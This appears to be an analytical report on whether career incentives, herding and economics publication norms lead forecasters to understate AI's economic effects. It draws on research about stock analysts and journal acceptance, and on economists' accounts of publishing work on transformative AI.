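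Marcelino counts analysts as having lost their jobs if they disappear from a database of forecasts, so an analyst who left for a better-paid post at a hedge fund is counted the same way as one who was fired. Marcelino considers such moves unlikely, but if bold people are also quicker to change careers, the data will overstate the penalty for boldness. The dissertation measures boldness as distance from the average forecast, so unusually high and unusually low earnings forecasts both count as bold. The results therefore support the idea that employers punish deviation, which encourages analysts to shade their forecasts toward the average, but not the idea that employers punish predictions of change or growth in particular.

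Experience and a good record seem to protect analysts who make bold forecasts. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more common among analysts who had been accurate before, had more experience or worked at larger brokerage houses, and less common among those who covered many industries. Analysts probably become bolder as their jobs become safer, or as they learn more about the companies they cover, because if brokerages push out bold beginners, departures alone should leave the veterans more timid.

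Clement and Tse also found that bold forecasts were more accurate than forecasts near the consensus, and concluded that bold forecasts incorporate more of what the analyst privately knows. This fits the theory of shading, but it doesn't prove that the other analysts were hiding anything, because an analyst who has discovered nothing new about a company has good reason to stay near the average.

Marinovic and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Owen Lamont, which found that older and more established economists made more extreme forecasts of growth and similar quantities, and that these forecasts were less accurate. The finding on age matches the evidence on analysts and counts against the model in which young managers are rash and older ones set in their ways. The finding on accuracy differs from the evidence on analysts, possibly because an analyst can learn things about a company that her rivals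 don't know, while economists who forecast growth mostly read the same official statistics. An economist's extreme forecast may then owe more to an unusual model, or to a wish for attention, than to better information. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth seem closer to Lamont's case, although someone who works in an AI laboratory may know things that other forecasters don't.

### Falling behind and catching up

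Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that stock analysts on average gave too much weight to their private information when forecasting earnings, which is the opposite of shading toward the consensus. The excess was larger when a forecast was more favourable than the consensus and smaller when it was less favourable. In less favourable forecasts, analysts sometimes gave their private information too little weight.

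Evidence suggests that stock analysts herd when they recommend buying or selling shares. Jegadeesh and Kim found that investors react more strongly to recommendations that break with the consensus, and this effect was clearest for bad news. Share prices, adjusted for normal returns, fell by an average of 4% after downgrades that moved away from the consensus and 2.4% after downgrades that moved toward it, according to EmoryBusiness' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011). Star analysts herded as much as others in their recommendations, whereas experienced analysts seem to herd less in their earnings forecasts.

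Rankings can change an analyst's incentives within a single year. The magazine *Institutional Investor* polls money managers annually to choose an "All-American" team of analysts, and brokerages reward its members well. Yin and Zhang studied the years 1991 to 2007 in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* and found that analysts who were behind partway through the contest were more likely to become bolder in the time left. The effect was stronger near the end of the contest and among inexperienced analysts. A beginner may therefore stay near the consensus while she is doing reasonably well, then make a bolder forecast once an ordinary one can no longer improve her ranking enough.

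In research summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), the further analysts were from the consensus, the less they responded to new earnings figures. Analysts who made extreme forecasts that were wrong, and stubbornly stuck to them, were less likely to make the All-American list.

### When employers reward optimism

Some employers care about the direction of a forecast as well as its distance from the consensus. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000 and recorded moves between prestigious firms, such as Goldman Sachs, and smaller ones. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down.

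When Hong and Kubik held accuracy constant, optimistic analysts (those who often forecast earnings above the consensus) were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. These are relative changes in small probabilities. Marcelino, using a somewhat different measure of prestige, found that only about 1.6% of the analysts in the sample moved up in a year, and a 90% increase would raise that to about 3%. Even so, optimism affected promotion more than accuracy did.

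Firms probably reward optimism because it brings in trading and investment-banking business. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had helped to issue, their risk of moving down depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also mattered less during the internet-share boom of 1996 to 2000, and optimism probably mattered more.

Hong and Kubik describe how Merrill Lynch lost one technology analyst, Jonathan Cohen, and hired another, Henry Blodget. Cohen used valuation models and could not accept the numbers that companies' managers gave out, while Blodget readily followed their projections. After the internet shares that Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill Lynch still assigned him to cover Microsoft, a coveted job. This single anecdote illustrates that a forecaster can keep a good position after a large error in the direction his employer prefers.

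The reward may also come from a future employer. Horton, Serafeim and Wu found that analysts who issued more biased forecasts for banks that might later hire them tended to have better careers. The pattern grew stronger after the 2003 settlement between US regulators and the largest investment firms.

These results are evidence for the kind of reward for optimism that critics attribute to AI companies, and the boom years look like an especially close parallel. They are weaker evidence that career incentives make economists too conservative, because a university economics department, unlike a brokerage, has no obvious product that sells better when its economists predict that growth will stay at 2%. If academics are penalized for predicting faster growth, the penalty has to come from journals, colleagues and hiring committees.

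### The forecaster who called the crash

People who correctly predict something almost nobody expected can benefit from the reputation for years. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that such a success can indicate poor judgement. They used forecasts of inflation and interest rates from *The Wall Street Journal* because the forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. In an interview in Marotta On Money's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), one of the researchers said that a bold prediction that comes true does not signal competence at all.

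Suppose inflation jumps unexpectedly in 4 of 40 periods. A cautious forecaster never predicts a jump, so she is right 36 times and misses all four jumps. A reckless forecaster predicts a jump in half the periods, chosen at random. On average, he catches two of the jumps but is right only 20 times in total. Anyone who judges the two only by the jumps will hire the worse forecaster, because making many extreme predictions gives a person more chances to be right about an extreme outcome.

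This reasoning applies to people who foresaw the rise of large language models. Their success is weak evidence that their next forecast will be right unless a reader also knows what else they predicted and how often they were wrong. But Denrell and Fang's data came from a survey whose rankings reward forecasters for standing out, which may have attracted people willing to gamble. Where people can lose their jobs over a failed bold forecast, they may make bold forecasts only when they have strong evidence, and a success would then deserve more credit.

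### Exaggerated forecasts of growth that were still too low

The same incentive to stand out may explain forecasts of economic growth in *Business Week*. Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model to 1,318 forecasts that the magazine collected at year-end from 1972 to 2004, as the number of forecasters rose from about 20 to more than 60.

They first estimated how much weight the forecasters gave to their private signals. When actual growth was one percentage point higher, forecasts were on average about 0.27 points higher, which in the model means a weight of 0.27. They then used the spread of the forecasts to estimate how noisy the signals were. The variance of the noise was about 6.5 times the variance of growth itself. A signal that poor deserves a weight of only

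1 / (1 + 6.5) = 0.13

The forecasters therefore exaggerated, giving their private information twice the weight it deserved. Yet their growth forecasts averaged 2.7%, below the actual average of 3.2%.

Both can be true because forecasts can be spread too widely around their average while that average is itself half a point off. Suppose normal growth is 3%, and two forecasters have private signals of 7% and −1%. Honest forecasts would be about 3.5% and 2.5%. If the forecasters give their signals double the proper weight, they publish about 4.1% and 1.9%. They have exaggerated in opposite directions, so their average is still 3%. Suppose instead that both believe normal growth is 2.5% and their signals are also half a point lower. They then publish about 3.6% and 1.4%. Their forecasts are still exaggerated, and the average is now half a point too low.

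A low forecast is therefore not necessarily a conservative one. *Business Week*'s forecasters were too pessimistic on average, but they were also too willing to depart from the consensus. Their pessimism may have been bad luck. The data cover only 33 years, and economists tend to make similar errors within a year, so the average error has a standard error of roughly 0.3 points if the years are independent. The average error of half a point is less than two standard errors from zero.

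Exaggeration also did little to help the group predict unusual years. If growth were 7% instead of the usual 3%, a weight of 0.27 would raise the average forecast only to about 4.1%. The evidence was so noisy that the group would have missed most of the boom even though each economist overreacted to her own evidence.

Marinovic and colleagues' estimate of exaggeration depends on assuming that forecasters share a prior and differ only in their signals. If some economists are always more optimistic about the economy than others, the model will count part of that disagreement as exaggeration. Overconfidence would also look like exaggeration, since forecasters who honestly overrate their own models give them too much weight. The estimate also assumes that forecasters behaved the same way for three decades, although a person's reputation changes over that time. The data show that forecasters gave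 too much weight to private information, but don't establish that they did so to win the contest.

### Forecasts without names

Anonymous surveys might separate forecasters' honest opinions from strategic ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which publishes individual forecasts under code numbers. The economist Dean Croushore, quoted by Marinovic and colleagues, explained that anonymity lets participants take an extreme position they believe in "without feeling pressure to conform to the consensus forecast." Participants also can't claim credit if they turn out to be right. Anonymity should therefore weaken the incentives to herd and to exaggerate.

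Anonymous forecasts should be more spread out than named ones if economists mainly shade their public forecasts toward the consensus, and less spread out if they mainly exaggerate their differences from it. Marinovic and colleagues found a wider spread in an anonymous survey than in the Business Economic Outlook, which names its forecasters.

The wider spread in the anonymous survey may mean that forecasters shade their public forecasts, but that fits badly with the exaggeration in *Business Week*. Marinovic and colleagues suggest instead that forecasters may exaggerate more in the anonymous survey, and say that the question needs more work. The two surveys also have different panels, so the anonymous one may include people who disagree more. Some economists fear that anonymous forecasters take less care because they aren't accountable, which would widen the spread without making the forecasts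 more honest.

Forecasters may not treat the anonymous survey as anonymous. People in the industry say forecasters often submit the forecast they have already prepared for publication. Writing a second one takes effort, and the survey's editor, who can see both, might notice that the public forecast was strategic. If forecasters submit the same number to both, comparing the two would not detect shading, because any distortion would appear in both.

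A better test would compare the same economist's named and anonymous forecasts for the same year. Marinovic and colleagues suggested this, noting that researchers can now see who is on the Philadelphia panel. Identical forecasts would still be hard to interpret, because the economist could have been honest in both or too busy to change a dishonest number.

### Twenty years without a grade

The analysts and economists in these studies received a grade every quarter or year, but an economist who forecasts AI's effect on growth in the 2040s may retire before anyone can check the forecast. This delay weakens some of the incentives more than others.

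Hong, Kubik and Solomon found a penalty for boldness among analysts of similar accuracy, which suggests that employers reacted to the distance from the consensus itself. A department or laboratory can do the same on the day a forecast appears, whereas a contest can reward boldness only once the result is known. The studies that Marinovic and colleagues review also found more herding when the environment was more uncertain and when the forecast horizon was longer. Those horizons were short compared with twenty years, but the direction of the effect supports the critics of low AI forecasts.

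However, forecasters can also get attention before the outcome is known. The researcher in the Marotta On Money interview gave the example of sports commentators, for whom being right matters much less than getting people to tune in to outrageous predictions. A forecaster who depends on attention could exaggerate for decades without losing a contest. Forecasters whose predictions aren't graded may therefore be timid in a university department and extreme on a podcast, even if they privately agree.

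The distortions that these studies measured are also small compared with the disagreement about AI. In the *Business Week* example, doubling the weight on private information moved a forecast by about half a percentage point. Economists who expect AI to add a few tenths of a point to annual growth differ from the boldest forecasters by ten points or more. Incentives could have much larger effects when forecasts are not checked against outcomes, but nobody has measured that in the records of analysts and economic forecasters.

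## Publication norms in economics and how referees treat unusual work

Academic economists' careers depend mostly on where they publish, not on quarterly grades like those brokerages give stock analysts. If the profession penalises work on transformative AI, much of the penalty should therefore come from editors and referees.

### Tenure and the five leading journals

A new economics professor at an American university typically has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. Her chances depend heavily on publishing in five journals: *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. Heckman and Moktan (2018), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, tracked economists whom the top 35 US departments hired between 1996 and 2010. They estimated that the chance of getting tenure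 in a first job was 29% with one article in these journals, 43% with two, and 63% with three or more. For work published elsewhere, the highest chance was 24%, with two articles in the leading journals of a specialised field.

Better economists may publish in better journals. To check this, Heckman and Moktan took economists with at least three articles and sorted them by how often other researchers cited their work. Economists in the most-cited quarter with nothing in the five journals were no more likely to get tenure than those in the least-cited quarter with one article there. Tenure committees may see merits that citations miss, so this doesn't isolate the effect of a journal's name. But young economists believe the name matters. Heckman and Moktan also asked junior professors to compare two candidates with work of equal quantity and quality, only one of whom had published it in the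 five journals. Respondents at top-ten departments gave that candidate an 89% chance of winning tenure over the other.

The five journals accepted 15% of submissions in 1980 and 6% in 2012. In *What's Worth Knowing?*, Andre and Falk (2025) cite an estimate that a successful paper at a top journal takes about three years from first submission to publication, so an economist with six years doesn't have time for many failures. Heckman, who edits one of the five journals, and Moktan argue that this pushes young economists toward follow-up work, which referees can judge more easily than pioneering work.

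### Hardness bias

In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, Akerlof (2020) argued that economists neglect important problems because the profession rewards "hard" research more than "soft" research. Hard research relies on formal mathematics or statistical evidence of cause and effect, while soft research relies more on verbal argument, interviews or judgement.

Akerlof's most famous paper, "The Market for 'Lemons'", explains how a market can collapse when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of what they sell. In the late 1960s the *American Economic Review* rejected it, saying it did not publish papers on such trivial subjects, and the *Review of Economic Studies* rejected it for much the same reason. He described both rejections in a 2001 essay, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* excerpts. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 1970, and it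 later helped him win a Nobel prize. Editors clearly can misjudge an unusual paper, but this one did reach a top journal, and we can't tell from one example how often good papers never do.

### Why work on transformative AI fits badly

Noy and Noy (2022) used Akerlof's idea in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics* to explain why economists had written so little about the very long-term future, including the future of AI. They described norms of typology, exclusion and omission.

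Publication norms in economics require a paper to be one of a few recognised types. A theory paper introduces a general mechanism or framework and proves results about it. An empirical paper estimates how a change affects an outcome. A structural paper builds a model of a particular market or economy and uses data to set its parameters.

Transformative AI is hard to study in any of the recognised kinds of economics paper. An empirical paper needs a change that has already happened, and usually a large dataset about it. A structural paper needs parameters, but the speed at which self-improving AI would advance can't be estimated from any past economy. A theory paper can do without data, but Noy and Noy think economists have little interest in models that rest on controversial assumptions about future AI. One of their examples is research that would improve forecasts of AI timelines by considering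 how rival developers and governments respond to one another. This research would have to combine recent data, expert forecasts and theory, so it would not fit any of the recognised kinds of paper.

Economists may mention interviews or case studies to motivate a model, but under the field's publication norms they can't build a paper on them. They also reject Delphi surveys, in which experts revise their forecasts after seeing what other experts think. These norms particularly hinder research on AI's long-run effects, where much of the evidence is expert judgement.

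Norms of omission cover work that economists tolerate but barely reward, such as books, policy analysis and highly speculative research. Even an article in *Nature* or *Science* helps an economist's career less than one in the top five economics journals. Noy and Noy conclude that research on the long-term future is a bad career move for a doctoral student who wants a tenure-track job.

They also think the norms do a lot of good and only want economists to apply them less rigidly. Economists are less likely than other social scientists to mistake a correlation for a cause, and they state their mechanisms more precisely. The norms also keep out forecasts that nobody can check. If an author predicts 20% growth in 2045 based on personal judgement, a referee has little else to examine.

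A reviewer of Noy and Noy's essay suggested two other explanations. Economists may never have heard the case for studying the very long term, or may reject it. They may also follow the interests of governments and bodies such as the World Bank, which weren't asking about it. Noy and Noy reply that most economists hadn't heard the case and would probably be receptive, but that their methodological standards would still hold them back. On funding, they say most economists would easily choose an article in the five journals over a large research grant. Both replies are plausible, but Noy and Noy offer no data for either.

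### What economists say they want

If economists approved of these norms, the lack of papers on transformative AI might just reflect their judgement about what good research looks like. Andre and Falk found that many don't approve. In 2020 they invited 53,779 economists who had recently published in the field's top 400 journals to take a survey, and based their main results on 7,794 replies. In early 2022 they asked another 1,136 economists to guess what those respondents had said:

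| Desired change | Economists who want it | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| More important questions, even at the cost of evidence on causation | 56% | 32% |
| More use of other disciplines | 79% | 41% |
| More disruptive research | 67% | 37% |

For each question, more than 90% of those guessing underestimated their colleagues' support for change. They also thought that journals reward the status quo. About 62% said a paper that puts causal evidence first would be easier to publish, while 17% said this of one that puts the importance of the question first. Eighty percent said that publishing in high-level journals was central to their choice of topic.

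Economists may therefore be stuck with norms that most of them dislike. Each expects her colleagues to want conventional work, so she produces it and may judge other people's papers by the same supposed standard. The editors of leading journals don't seem to be the obstacle, since 54% of editorial board members at the top 50 journals wanted more important questions and 65% wanted more disruptive research. This complicates Noy and Noy's suggestion that reformers focus on winning over senior gatekeepers, because most of them already favour change in principle.

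Only about 15% of the invited economists replied, and dissatisfied economists may have been more likely to reply. It is also easy to endorse "important questions" in a survey. Andre and Falk addressed this in a smaller follow-up by telling respondents to consider only cases where the more important question meant weaker causal evidence, and support for change was even stronger. But none of the survey questions mentioned AI. A referee may want more disruptive research in general and still think a paper on superintelligence is bad.

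Andre and Falk also suggest, without testing it, that editors and referees may mind publishing a bad paper more than rejecting a good one. This would hurt unusual work most, because referees find its quality hardest to assess.

### Do referees punish novelty?

Researchers have tested the broader claim that reviewers mark down novel work, though mostly outside economics. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading medical research university. They recruited 142 faculty members to evaluate 150 proposals and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each person, which produced 2,130 evaluations. The researchers scored a proposal as more novel if it combined medical keywords that earlier publications had not combined.

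Highly novel proposals received lower scores. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, according to a summary from Innovation Growth Lab. Among 150 proposals, that is about seven places. The random assignment rules out the possibility that harsh reviewers happened to get the novel proposals, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign novelty, so novel proposals may have been weaker in ways their controls missed.

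Their tests suggested that reviewers had trouble evaluating unfamiliar ideas, and found little sign that reviewers were acting strategically. Doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the penalty. If economics referees behave similarly, they could hold back papers on transformative AI even if they aren't worried about their own reputations.

In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had paired. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in their field over 15 years, but not over the first three. A young economist who writes such a paper may therefore get the credit only after her department has decided on her tenure. Highly novel papers also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. But Wang and colleagues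 saw only published papers, so they couldn't tell whether prestigious journals had rejected the novel ones or their authors had never submitted them there.

In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Misha Teplitskiy, Hao Peng and colleagues (2022) examined about 27,000 submissions, including rejected manuscripts, to 49 journals. These included the biology journal *Cell* and 47 journals from a physics publisher. They again measured novelty by unusual combinations in the reference list. The most novel fifth of submissions were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novel papers even among those with similar referee recommendations.

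But conventional references helped more. A paper can cite mostly familiar combinations of journals and a few unusual ones, and Teplitskiy and colleagues measured the two features separately. The most conventional fifth of submissions had a 16.3-point advantage over the least conventional fifth. The journals therefore favoured new ideas that authors had connected firmly to existing research.

This is good evidence that journals aren't generally biased against novelty, but it is weaker evidence about how they treat papers on explosive growth. None of the 49 journals publishes economics, and scientists with very unusual papers may not submit them to *Cell*. Reference lists also don't measure how radical a conclusion is. An economist could predict the end of human labour while citing only standard growth theory, and the paper would count as conventional.

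### Climate science as a comparison

Climate scientists also forecast large changes decades ahead, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* that the field's assessments had underestimated several effects of global warming. For instance, sea level had risen faster than the central projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses the research. They attributed the bias partly to scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation, which can make a dramatic result seem to need more evidence than a mild one.

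The NASA climatologist James Hansen had made a more personal version of the argument in *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise* (2007). He recalled that a lawyer asked him to name glaciologists who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't immediately name one, although several had told him privately that they were deeply concerned. If he judged their private views correctly, they were either understating their forecasts in public or staying silent.

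Later IPCC reports moved in the direction Hansen expected. For its highest-emissions scenario, the 2007 report projected a rise of 26 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, and the 2021 report projected 63 to 101 centimetres for a similar one. But the 2007 report had openly left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists couldn't yet model them well, which looks more like hardness bias than fear for one's reputation. Hansen also illustrated his concern with a calculation in which the ice sheets' contribution doubled every decade and raised the sea by about five metres this century, far above the later projections, so some of his colleagues may have kept quiet because they thought he was wrong.

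One could object that Brysse and colleagues chose their cases because the forecasts had been too low, although they acknowledged that scientists sometimes overpredict. The IPCC's 2007 assessment also claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too soon, and the panel later withdrew the claim. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) ran a more systematic test in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checking 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. If norms of restraint biased these projections downward, the effect was too small to make most of them inaccurate.

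The economics of climate change is a closer parallel to the economics of AI. Noy and Noy criticise the economist William Nordhaus's influential climate model, in which damage to the world economy depends on warming since preindustrial times, ΔT, in degrees Celsius:

damage = 0.00236 × ΔT²

Three degrees of warming reduces output by about 2% under this formula, and six degrees by about 8.5%. The formula includes no tipping points and no uncertainty about the coefficient. Noy and Noy blame these omissions on a preference for tractable mathematics and a refusal to use expert forecasts of extreme risks. The coefficient wasn't arbitrary, since Nordhaus based it on published damage estimates and added an allowance for what they omitted. But those estimates barely covered catastrophes, for which researchers had no data.

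Economists can publish on catastrophe when they make the argument mathematically. In 2009, Martin Weitzman used a theorem to argue in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, a respected journal outside the top five, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can break down when extreme outcomes are likely enough.

### What journals have published on transformative AI

Noy and Noy wrote in 2022 that serious economic work on transformative AI had not reached the leading journals. Prominent economists had written about it, but in working papers or book chapters. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) was a partial exception, published in one of the American Economic Association's specialised journals. Nordhaus tested whether economic data showed signs of accelerating toward explosive growth, and concluded that such growth was not near. Because he used historical data and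 reached a reassuring conclusion, editors did not have to relax the norms much to publish the paper.

The Association's journal for short papers, *American Economic Review: Insights*, went further in 2024 by publishing Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, which examines how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In one of Jones's examples, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction every year. If people value each doubling of their consumption equally, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster as people get richer, they should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%.

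In the same year the journal published Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which shows that society should adopt a powerful but risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster potential growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

Both papers apply standard economic models to an unusual subject, the combination that Teplitskiy and colleagues found journals favour. Neither tries to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Nordhaus, Jones and Acemoglu were already famous, so their success doesn't show that an unknown economist could publish the same work. Some authors report repeated rejections of papers on AI and extinction.

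The National Bureau of Economic Research, the main network of academic economists in the United States, has also organised a volume called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. It shows that leading economists no longer treat the subject as disreputable. But its chapters were invited, and such work was already usually published as book chapters when Noy and Noy complained.

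AI is an acceptable topic in the five journals. In 2025 the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published *Generative AI at Work*, in which Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer-support workers solved per hour by an average of 15%. They had data on more than 5,000 workers and a clear comparison, because the company introduced the assistant at different times for different workers. No economist can yet collect such data on AI that replaces most human labour.

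### Missing papers and mistaken beliefs

Journals can give a misleading picture of economists' opinions even if nobody misreports a belief. Suppose 30 of 100 economists think AI could plausibly cause explosive growth, and each of the 100 writes one paper that reflects her view. If journals accept 20% of the conventional papers but only 5% of the speculative ones, they will publish, on average, 14 conventional papers and 1.5 speculative ones. A reader who judged the profession by its journals would conclude that about 10% of economists take explosive growth seriously, rather than 30%.

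When economists want a numerical forecast, hard methods tend to produce a low one. Acemoglu's formula for AI's effect on productivity, for example, needs an estimate of how much AI cuts the cost of each task, and economists can measure that only for systems that already exist. If later systems are much more capable, an estimate based on current ones will be too low, even if its author is honest and unafraid. Hard methods do allow some dramatic conclusions, since a theorist can prove that growth explodes under certain assumptions. They also don't guarantee a modest forecast a place in the top five journals. Acemoglu's low estimate appeared in *Economic Policy*, which is not one of them.

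Missing papers can also change what economists believe. Andre and Falk's respondents underestimated their colleagues' support for change by 24 to 38 percentage points. If economists misjudge one another's views on AI as badly, an economist who privately thinks explosive growth is plausible may take the shortage of papers as a sign that her colleagues have considered the idea and rejected it. She might then sincerely lower her own estimate, and even an anonymous survey would record the lower number.

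## What economists say about the cost of taking transformative AI seriously

A few economists who work on transformative AI have described how journals and colleagues reacted to them. Their accounts sometimes include the reasons editors and referees gave, which publication statistics leave out. But the people who write these accounts usually have a grievance or a cause.

### Seven rejections without review

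Jakub Growiec, a growth theorist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, gave the most detailed account in 2025. He had written *The Economics of p(doom)* with Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability of human extinction, usually from AI. Growiec and Prettner compare futures that range from enormous wealth to extinction after AI takes control, and find that a planner who cared about human welfare would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, even if it were unlikely.

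Seven journals rejected the paper without sending it to referees. One was *Futures*, a journal devoted to foresight, whose editors said the topic was outside its scope. Growiec quoted only this decision, and it is the clearest sign in his account of resistance to the topic itself.

The number of rejections is hard to interpret. If journals rejected half of all submissions without review, an ordinary paper would get seven such rejections in a row less than 1% of the time. If they rejected 70%, it would happen about 8% of the time. Economists submit thousands of papers a year, so some will have a run like this by chance. Authors whose first submission succeeds rarely write about it.

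### What the referees disliked

Another journal did send the paper to two referees, then rejected it. Both referees objected to the method, complaining that the extinction probabilities lacked factual support, and one called them highly subjective. Growiec answered that nobody can measure how often humanity goes extinct after losing control of a superhuman AI, and that the main result holds for most probabilities, even very small ones. If referees applied their standard consistently, they would reject every paper about an unprecedented event. Hardness bias can therefore keep a topic out of journals even when nobody dislikes the topic.

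One referee also found the definition of "alignment" (making an AI's goals compatible with human flourishing) too abstract, with no practical way to implement it. No author could have met this demand, because nobody has solved the alignment problem, so in practice the referee was objecting to the topic. The same referee thought it too absolute to assume that people could never reverse an AI takeover. This was an ordinary request to relax an assumption, though Growiec joked that he had forgotten about action-film heroes. If people could reverse a takeover, it would do less damage, and preventing it would be worth less.

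Growiec suspects that thoughts of extinction frighten editors, and that they see nothing to gain from correctly predicting doom, since nobody would survive to give them credit. He has no direct evidence of their motives, and the objections he quoted don't suggest that the referees found the subject disreputable. In a later online comment, he gave a simpler explanation: reviewers hate unfamiliar setups, editors prefer to play it safe, and small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

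Seminar audiences received the paper well. Growiec and Prettner discussed it at a research workshop in Paris and at a joint seminar of the Polish and Swiss central banks. Poland's National Science Centre funded the work through a grant with a title about whether artificial general intelligence will bring "Extinction or Cornucopia". A public funder and two central banks were evidently willing to be associated with the question.

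Growiec's experience was the opposite of what we would expect if economists privately took extinction seriously but feared for their reputations. In that case, they should have been cool toward the paper in public and kinder as anonymous referees. Some of the contrast may come from politeness, since a seminar guest loses nothing by being friendly, and some from economists who think the subject is silly staying away. But editors made seven of the eight decisions without referees, and because editors sign their names, they might worry about how a paper on human extinction would look in their journal.

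The paper's prospects have since improved. In the April 2026 version, Growiec and Prettner thank two anonymous reviewers and an editor, Angus Chu, who is co-editor-in-chief of the journal *Economic Modelling*, according to the University of Macau's *Editorial Positions* (2026). In May, Growiec and Prettner (2026) posted replication files for "the article", which suggests a journal had accepted it or was close to doing so.

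Growiec had also published on the subject before. He submitted *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) to a journal in Vilnius, which received it in July 2023 and accepted it eight months later. Another researcher told him that about ten of their own papers on transformative AI had passed peer review after many rejections. This suggests that such papers do get published, but late and in less prestigious journals. Growiec was already a professor, but the same delay could prevent a young economist from getting a permanent post.

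### Being thought a crank

The economist Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and previously worked at OpenAI. In a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026), he argues that machines that can do everything people can would transform the economy almost immediately. He felt odd writing it, expecting his economist friends to ask why he was wasting time on ideas "so obviously wrong" and his AI friends to ask the same about ideas "so obviously right".

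This is a small social penalty, and it came from both sides. It also suggests that his economist friends disagree with him, not that they secretly agree and are afraid to say so. Cunningham had worked on the economics of AI for two years before he felt he was taking AGI literally. He seems to have been silent about its full consequences until then because he hadn't thought the idea through, and many other economists may be in the same position.

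Joel Becker, a colleague of Cunningham's who left academic economics, argues in *Economists, mobilize* (Becker, 2026) that economists should take transformative AI seriously even if their colleagues think they're cranks. He writes that this is clearly worth it, partly because those colleagues' view will soon be untenable. Talking to economists about AI reminds him of March 2020, when he arrived at Heathrow in gloves and a mask and his family laughed at him. He asks how many economists would disagree with Cunningham's argument that AI has a more than 10% chance of surpassing people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and that economists should treat this as urgently as they treated COVID.

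Becker adds in a footnote that he knows tenured professors in top-ten departments who "privately agree". This is the most direct testimony that economists hide their opinions, but the claim these professors agree with is modest. An economist who gives such AI a 15% chance can honestly publish a central forecast of 2% growth, because she thinks the technology probably won't arrive in time. Her private agreement with Becker would be evidence that she stays silent about a risk, but not that she shades her forecast.

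These professors also have tenure, so if fear keeps them quiet, it is probably fear of losing their colleagues' respect. They may also feel they have nothing useful to add. Becker expects many economists to give that excuse, and thinks it's very wrong.

### How hidden opinions could surface

Becker wants economists to set off a "preference cascade", in which people reveal their hidden opinions once enough others have revealed theirs. The economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

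Suppose 100 economists all privately think AI could transform the economy. One will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. After the first economist speaks, the others follow one by one until all 100 have spoken. But if the second economist is slightly more timid and waits for two people to speak, nobody follows the first, and the profession appears to contain one outlier and 99 sceptics, even though its private opinions are the same.

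If economists resemble this example, a small push could change what they say very quickly, without any new evidence about AI. Each person who speaks up also makes it easier for the next to do so, which is why Becker asks individuals to act. But a cascade can go too far, because once most colleagues have endorsed the new view, doubters have a reason to keep quiet, and public agreement may exceed private agreement.

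The example assumes that everyone privately agrees that AI will transform the economy. Becker's footnote is some evidence that a few people do. If most economists sincerely doubt it, people brave enough to speak out could still persuade them, but those economists would be changing their minds rather than admitting what they already believed.

### Contradicting Acemoglu

One participant in an online discussion in April 2026 argued that Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity had probably done more than most things to stifle the field, because anyone who says such a famous economist is wrong had better be very sure of being right. The theory of herding supports the general idea that a famous economist's low forecast makes high forecasts risky for others.

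An economist in the same discussion replied that colleagues had been dismissing AI's effects on jobs long before Acemoglu's 2024 paper. Growiec likewise considered the paper a symptom of economists' lack of interest and probably not its cause. In his experience, economists' view of the world excludes sudden disruption.

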